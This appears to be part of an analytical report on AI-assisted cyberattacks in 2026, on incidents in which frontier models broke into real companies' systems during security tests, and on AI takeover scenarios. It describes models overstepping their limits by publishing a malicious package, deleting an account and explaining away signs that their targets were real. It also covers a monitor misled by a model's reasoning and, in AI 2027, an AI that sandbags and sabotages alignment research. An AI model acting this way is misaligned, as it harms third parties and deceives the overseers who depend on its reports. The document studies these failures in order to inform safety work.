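| Operator | What AI did | Targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked spies | Ran deceptive email campaigns, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight organisations |
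| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws, surveyed foreign government networks | About 50 organisations | At least three |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Did nearly all the work in some thefts | No total given | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among others |
| One French-speaking activist | Wrote attack tools and a search engine for stolen personal data | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
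| A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked many companies in parallel | About 30 AI companies in four days, among others | At least one AI company |

The activist got into a third of the targets, apparently a higher rate than the Chinese state group managed in 2025, but this doesn't mean the activist was more skilled. The activist attacked political parties, news outlets and think tanks, which probably had weaker security than the large technology companies, banks and government agencies the state group attacked. Anthropic's target counts also include some organisations that attackers had only surveyed or planned to attack. The rates are therefore about as hard to compare as the counts of Aum Shinrikyo's attacks.

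The undergraduates are a good example of sub-experts, because it would be misleading to call them either novices or experts. They were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Their group's AI system found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network devices in one month.

Speed was the biggest advantage for some of the criminals. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But another exposed the address of their own server and several passwords. The criminal who attacked AI companies tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed in more than a dozen ways.

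### What kind of skill AI replaces

Anthropic goes too far in concluding from these cases that state and criminal attackers now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication. Amazon's attacker and the Chinese state group both used AI heavily, but Amazon's attacker could not recover when a plan failed, while the state group built a system that could adapt its next requests to what it found.

A separate Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts it had banned found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in "orchestration", meaning how well they organise AI agents and tools into an operation, and not in technical skill. Organisational ability is also part of competence, so on this evidence competence still matters, but a different part of it does.

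AI seems to help attackers less with staying hidden. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers use ready-made software that lets AI agents run an intrusion, and one such tool was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The NCSC says these tools are fast, thorough and cheap, but also "noisy", so an alert defender can easily detect them. Future versions may be quieter. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and the agency says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

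### Tests on simulated networks

The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 intrusion cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Anthropic's more capable Mythos models don't appear in any of the cases. Capability evaluations are therefore a better guide than these cases to what attackers may soon be able to do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

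By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

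GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it would probably beat this network again. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all the attempts were on one network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

Zero Energy was also easier than a real target in several ways. A setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't apply directly to someone using the public version. But someone who stole the model's weights or downloaded an equally capable open-weight model wouldn't face those safeguards.

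The most important difference is that nobody was defending the network. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that leads a defender to stop the attack. The attacker would finish about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance at each step were only 1%, the attacker would finish about 72% of the time. A model that always finishes on an undefended network could therefore fail most of the time against an alert company and still usually succeed against a careless one. Defenders also have to respond quickly, because a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop a five-hour attack.

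RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, because models may soon beat every test without them. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's earlier break-in. A company that cleans up only part of an intrusion could therefore make the next one cheaper.

Tests on real software gave less extreme results than Zero Energy. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on finding unknown flaws in real systems. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

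### What cheap attempts change

The cost of an attempt also affects how many attacks there will be. In AISI's tests, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download (The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*). If a success earns $1,000, then by Florêncio and Herley's test an $85 attempt is worth making only if it has at least an 8.5% chance of success, while a $1.19 attempt needs about a 0.12% chance.

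This comparison exaggerates the change, because the cheaper model may succeed less often and criminals still have other work to do, such as laundering money and avoiding arrest. But many small organisations may have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time, and cheap AI weakens that protection.

Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the best closed models on the weakly defended range. If that gap held, they would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026. However, AISI has warned that it can't predict from its earlier measurements whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

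### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in October.

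If people find more flaws and attackers exploit the same share of them, the number of exploited flaws rises. Suppose people find 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% each year. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000. If attackers could exploit at most 500 flaws a year, the share would fall to 0.5% in the second year.

At the start of November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in flaws. That fits the second case better, though attackers may not have caught up yet. The "marked rise" that the NCSC reported later that month doesn't settle the question either, since some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

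Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them and the owners of the affected computers install the fixes. When WannaCry spread, many British hospitals still hadn't installed the fix for the flaw it exploited.

Defenders also have less freedom to automate their work. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, partly because autonomous defence systems aren't yet reliable enough (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital's defensive agent might shut down the hospital's own equipment by mistake, while an attacker whose agent fails can usually try another target. The agency also blames years of under-investment in computer security, or "tech on the cheap" (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

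### SaferAI's four factors

More successful attacks could come from more attackers, more attempts by each attacker or a better chance of success. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, separates these possibilities in nine models of different cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate risk roughly as

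expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors together make up N in Anterola and colleagues' formula. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if a model reached a given score on two standard hacking tests.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large one. If AI made each of the four factors 1.5 times as large, the expected damage would be about five times as large (1.5⁴). A capability evaluation mostly informs estimates of the chance of success, so on its own it would miss much of that increase.

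These results rely on a lot of judgement. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had AI systems play the part of experts, and one human checked the output for implausible figures. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The simulated experts usually expected AI to increase those quantities less than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

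### How much AI could add to the danger from worms

Most of the recent attackers stole data from chosen victims, but a worm could do far more damage. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti, one of whom built the epidemic model, estimate how much AI could add to the risk from worms.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is building an "elite exploit", a tool that can take control of widely used software remotely, without anyone clicking on anything. EternalBlue was one, and WannaCry and NotPetya followed soon after it leaked. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder. Halstead and Righetti take those regular releases as evidence that many people would be willing to release a worm if they could make one.

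The scenario assumes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. By default, it also assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. In the risk model, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year. Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters also directly estimated the total damage from all such worms. Their median estimates rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

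The experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed on the reasons for it, especially how willing states are to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already are. Both affect how much AI would add to the risk. Leading states can probably build elite exploits already, so if they are willing to release worms, much of the danger exists without AI. If they aren't, more of the danger depends on attackers who still lack the skill to build such exploits. And if mid-level attackers are more capable than they seem, AI would add less than the scenario suggests.

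The survey had only 17 to 21 people in each round, and Halstead and Righetti treat its results as rough orders of magnitude. It also shows how quickly an assumption about an AI system's competence can become outdated. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. The survey ended in January 2026, and Mythos Preview appeared in April. Halstead and Righetti don't think its release met the scenario's criteria, because the public never got a version without strong safeguards, but they now consider both forecasts conservative.

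Most respondents thought safeguards would reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers. Several doubted that giving vetted defenders the model four months before everyone else would allow enough time. The slow patching before WannaCry somewhat supports those doubts.

### More attackers, more skill or slow defenders?

The evidence from documented cases is stronger for AI letting each attacker try more targets than for AI creating new attackers. Several of the operators were already criminals or spies, and the published accounts rarely establish whether the others would have attacked without AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much.

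AI has also raised attackers' skill, though unevenly. It helped the students search for unknown flaws, but it didn't enable Amazon's attacker to deal with a well-protected network. So far, attacks seem to have succeeded more because defenders were slow than because attackers had new technical skill, since most of the attackers used known weaknesses that their victims could have fixed.

That could change if attackers get models as capable as the ones that beat Zero Energy. Suppose attackers try every organisation equally often, and succeed in 30% of attempts against the worst-defended tenth and 1% of attempts against the rest. The overall success rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the successes are against the worst-defended tenth. Bringing that group up to the standard of the others would cut successful attacks by 74%. If better AI then raises the success rate against the well-defended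 organisations from 1% to 10%, the overall rate rises to 12%, and most of the victims are organisations that had taken basic precautions. Bringing the worst-defended tenth up to their standard would then prevent only 17% of successful attacks.

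## Mistakes by AI companies in running and testing their models

Tests on simulated networks are safe only if the AI company and its contractors keep the model inside the network, watch what it does and can stop it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests.

OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. In most of the other cases, the test environment was already connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out.

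### How the tests reached the internet

All four companies had used tests from Irregular, the firm that also tested Astra on real software. In a "capture the flag" test, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

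In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check invented names against existing companies and sites, but missed this match because the site was little known. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a model that attacked a real website after the same kind of coincidence.

The open connection seems to have come from a misunderstanding as much as a mistake. Irregular sometimes deliberately provides internet access because real attackers have it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side may have assumed that the other was checking. The testing was also rushed, since Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

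During testing, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which replied that Anthropic had already disclosed the same problem. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

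Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. According to Sabin, Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

### Four Claude models and the signs of reality

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four incidents, each involving a different model.

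| Model | What went wrong with the task | How it treated signs of reality | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't quit | Assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information |
| Opus 4.7 | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it had permission | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
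| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica | Broke into one company's system, then stopped |
| Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that required a public software registry | Explained the signs away | Published a malicious package, then entered a security company's database |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It noted that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. The registry removed its package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it.

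Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have identified the systems in the incident as real by showing fresh copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the systems as real in about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, this time with stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these replays, the model said its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test about as often as before. It gave up the original upload only after a message stated outright that it was on the public internet.

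Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction to stay out reduced it to zero.

The research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name. In July, Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign that newer models behaved better. But when researchers replayed the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

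### The company's error and the model's conduct

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards finishing the task.

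None of the four incidents would have happened if the internet had been closed, as intended, whatever the models were like. Some of them probably still would have happened with a better model if the internet had been open. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, where the only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. These rates may be too high, because the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

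Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so a closed connection would not solve the problem everywhere.

Anthropic's mistakes also affected what the models did. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit when its target became unreachable, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

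Mythos 5 was reckless partly because of a choice Anthropic made in training. The company had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. Employees found the other version much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. A threat model that treats model misbehavior and company mistakes as unrelated leaves out this connection.

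### How long detection took

Anthropic found three of the incidents on 24 July, the day after it started looking. The earliest of these had happened in April. The fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic's search took one day but came after a delay of months, which suggests that the main problem was that nobody had looked. Anthropic began the search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face's own security team had detected and stopped that break-in, according to Allens (2026).

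Irregular offers a partial defence. The logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so an ordinary alarm would go off constantly. The incidents also tended to come late in a run, after hundreds of steps. But Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time for someone to step in, and someone could have checked the network connection beforehand without reading any logs.

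Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes that followed. The company paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Its partners must now verify the network before each test, confirm that the task is solvable and state what the model may attack. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the setup allows access by mistake. Irregular has promised to do more manual review and to recheck company names, because someone can register a matching website after the test is built.

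Some existing safeguards would not have helped much. Anthropic tested one of its older monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

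### Errors in training

Companies also make mistakes while training models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one. The researchers were training a model to write text that people rated highly, but a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write text that people would rate poorly. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the text close to natural language, and the model stayed fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

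OpenAI made a second error when it trusted good test results over its testers' doubts. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because its other tests and a small trial with users looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

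Anthropic reported a different kind of failure from early 2026. Several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to reward or punish a model for its written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because the model might learn to hide what it is really doing. The company was also creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

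Anthropic disclosed more errors in its August risk report. In one of them, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

### What the companies can say for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI published most of this voluntarily, including details that made them look bad. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript. Google is a weaker example of voluntary disclosure. It confirmed its three incidents after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the companies concerned.

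The known harm was limited. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies that were scanning for such packages. It found no sign that Claude had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond the test. The cyber safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the models ran without them.

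This is a fair argument about severity, but it is little evidence that the companies were in control. In Anthropic's cases, the harm stayed small largely because the models were only trying to finish an exercise and because the registry removed the package quickly. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester made a similar point about Meta in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, where she questioned the company's containment, its real-time monitoring and how it decides to reduce safeguards for a test (Blunt Rochester, 2026).

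These disclosures give a rough rate of harmful model runs, but not enough information to calculate how often AI companies make mistakes. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at one in 23,500, a company that ran 10,000 such tests would have about a 35% chance of at least one incident if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because four of the six harmful runs affected the same company.

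That rate doesn't show how often companies set up tests badly. Estimating that would require knowing how many test environments companies had built and how many had faults, including faults nobody found or published. Anthropic's later review found "various" misconfigurations in its internal tests. Models had used them without compromising any outside system, so harmless faults are probably more common than the published incidents suggest. A company that searches hard for faults and publishes them will also look worse than one that does neither.

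### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can partly make up for this, because they may see what a company hasn't published. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, says that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument about misalignment. It first claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they would be bad at doing harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

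In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

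A low risk estimate could go out of date with the next model if it depends on the AI system's incompetence. As an invented example, a model might have a 10% chance of being badly misaligned. If it has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the safeguards fail half the time, the risk is 0.05%. The risk is the same if it has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the safeguards fail 1% of the time. If a new model is certainly able to cause one and the other numbers stay the same, the first estimate rises a hundredfold, to 5%, while the second only doubles, to 0.1%. In METR's view, Anthropic's estimate is closer to the first case.

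The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal report and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Later reviews should have more evidence, since Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR is also investigating the test incidents.

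METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with extensive access to private data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reviewers make mistakes too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and that it had accidentally left an internal connection exposed in May, though it believes attackers obtained no sensitive information.

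### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two theories of dangerous organisations differ on how much to trust a careful company. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which was prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity, which means that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

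Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at nearby bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. Sagan concluded that extra safeguards can create new dangers, and that organisations learn poorly from near misses because the people involved have reasons to play them down.

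Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley developed the second theory, high reliability, by studying organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few serious accidents despite dangerous work. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, described the habits behind such records. Staff treat small failures as warnings and distrust simple explanations. They also let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank, so even a junior sailor can halt a landing on a carrier.

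Normal accident theory relies on complexity and coupling, which are hard to measure, so almost any accident can look "normal" afterwards. High reliability theorists chose to study organisations with good records, but Sagan showed that a good record can owe a lot to luck.

The 2026 incidents only partly fit Perrow's theory. Some involved an unusual combination of faults. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system only after it had disabled its target, the quit command had failed and the internet had turned out to be open. The damage from the reversed reward in 2019 also came from two sign errors combined. But the tests weren't tightly coupled, because they ran for many hours. One routine network check would also have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, so they are poor evidence that accidents are inevitable.

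High reliability theory better explains what was missing. Nobody verified the connection, OpenAI went ahead with a release despite its expert testers' doubt, and reviewers at Anthropic did not act on correct warnings. Anthropic's freeze on its training tasks and its new rules for partners are the kind of response Weick would recommend.

Even so, AI companies may not be able to become as reliable as aircraft carrier crews. Those crews repeat the same operations with equipment that changes slowly, while AI companies release new models every few months and compete to release them faster. Sagan's warning about safeguards also fits AI companies better than Perrow's warning about coupling. The Mythos 5 transcript misled the monitor in the same way that the model had misled itself, so the model and the monitor were not independent safeguards. The tests and inspections at Dugway were not independent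 either.

Coupling may also tighten. A person had hours to stop these tests, but companies are handing more of the monitoring to AI systems because there are too many transcripts for people to read. If agents also start working faster and in large groups, a fault could spread before anyone reads about it, and Perrow's theory would then fit AI companies much better than it did in 2026.

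## How stories of AI takeover portray AIs, companies and governments

Anyone who writes a story about an AI takeover has to decide how clever the AI is, how well its developer runs it and how quickly governments react. Risk estimates also depend on assumptions about competence, but these are easier to see in a story because they determine what the characters do.

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an online scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

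### The plot of AI 2027

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps develop the next. China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is a few months behind. In early 2026, Agent-1 is like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times faster.

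In AI 2027, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 secretly sabotages research that could expose its misalignment, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The weaker Agent-3 catches it. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Other tools detect thoughts about deception, but they also raise false alarms, so the evidence stays circumstantial.

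After a whistleblower tells the press, the White House and OpenBrain set up a joint committee to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. The table shows how capable each actor is throughout the story.

| Turning point | The AI | OpenBrain | US government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 (February 2027) | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | Has employed Chinese spies for years, but notices the theft | Tightens security too late and retaliates with little effect | Copies the model in under two hours |
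| Agent-3 automates coding (March to May 2027) | Programs better than any human, but is honest only where researchers can check | Can't tell whether its alignment training worked | Expects human-level AI soon, but disagrees about what it means | Still has one spy inside OpenBrain |
| Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain (September 2027) | Outthinks its overseers, but gets caught | Finds the sabotage after putting Agent-4 in charge of its computer security | Has a small group planning for a rogue AI, which it considers unlikely | Is two months behind |
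| "Race" ending | Wins everyone's trust, then kills humanity in 2030 | Makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs | Rejects a treaty because it is winning | Sees the danger and offers large concessions |
| "Slowdown" ending | Tells lies that contradict each other | Brings in outside experts and shuts Agent-4 down | Moves rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain | Chooses a convenient alignment method that fails |

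The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other. Two changed votes therefore separate extinction from survival, although everyone is equally competent in both endings.

In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, people perform very well after the vote. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, then questions isolated copies from different weeks about their research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and the humans catch them lying. The company quickly vets several dozen outside researchers, and about three months after the vote it has a transparent, aligned model. For comparison, the CDC took 23 days to replace its faulty COVID-19 test kits, although OpenBrain has help from superhuman AI that the CDC lacked.

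Kokotajlo and colleagues make every actor more competent at some things than at others. China's spies are excellent, but its leaders fall into wishful thinking about alignment. When American diplomats later offer China a test for its own AI, China runs the test in data centres whose security the AI may already control. OpenBrain builds brilliant systems, but mostly stops its security team from adopting measures that would slow research.

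### A brilliant AI or an inept civilisation?

In March 2026, Ihor Kendiukhov argued that famous takeover stories, including *AI 2027*, usually pit a brilliant AI against a fairly functional civilisation. He suspects the writers are addressing sceptics who expect people to respond sensibly, so the AI has to be extraordinary to win. He thinks writers neglect the scenario in which a moderately able AI faces a civilisation that handles new technology badly.

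In Kendiukhov's example, AI systems slightly better than human scientists work with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The work is slow and partly documented in public. The people who notice have no power to stop it, and those with power are busy or think the fears are exaggerated. Kendiukhov still expects superintelligence to be deadly, but he argues that a much weaker AI might be deadly too.

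One commenter replied that Kokotajlo does not consider the US government in *AI 2027* competent. This claim is second-hand, but the plot supports it. Officials are repeatedly surprised by the speed of progress, and the President defers to advisers from the technology industry. In the race ending, he turns down a treaty with a frightened rival.

Kendiukhov is still partly right, because the government in the story has poor judgement but carries out its decisions well. It gets most of OpenBrain's staff through security clearance within two months and uses wiretaps to catch the last Chinese spy. In the slowdown ending, it shuts down the advanced projects of five rival companies, which cooperate instead of suing. Ordinary blunders, like the network that AI companies left open during their 2026 security tests, play little part in the plot.

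*AI 2027* also rules out the kind of disaster Kendiukhov has in mind. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. Outside testers have found that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon, but its safeguards are extremely hard to bypass, so terrorists get little use out of it as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers. If the safeguards had been weaker, or if the model had been stolen in a theft like the one in February, the scenario might have ended before Agent-4 existed.

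The same group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), depends on much more competent governments. In it, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so it isn't evidence that they now think governments are more competent.

Another commenter objected that low competence everywhere makes extinction less likely. Advanced AI depends on working chip factories, software and research teams, and a disaster caused by incompetence could wreck these before it killed everyone. This is a good argument about extinction, but it doesn't rule out disasters that kill millions. It also depends on competence being similar across tasks, and the AI companies have built very capable models while making elementary mistakes in testing them.

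### Disasters without a mastermind

Two other writers expect a catastrophe, if one happens, to have no single cause. One is Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. His personal essay *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) gives his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole.

The company leaders in Hobbhahn's story understand that they are in a race, that at least three companies are within six months of each other, and that the winner will gain enormous power. They can barely control the AI they have, and they reach superintelligence between six months and three years later. The government has no emergency plan, and the armed forces rely on the companies to explain the technology. The risks of war, terrorism, a power grab and a rogue AI all increase together, and Hobbhahn can't predict which will cause the disaster.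 Each actor's choices are reasonable given its incentives, so the incompetence is mostly in how they coordinate, which an analyst who rated the actors one by one could miss.

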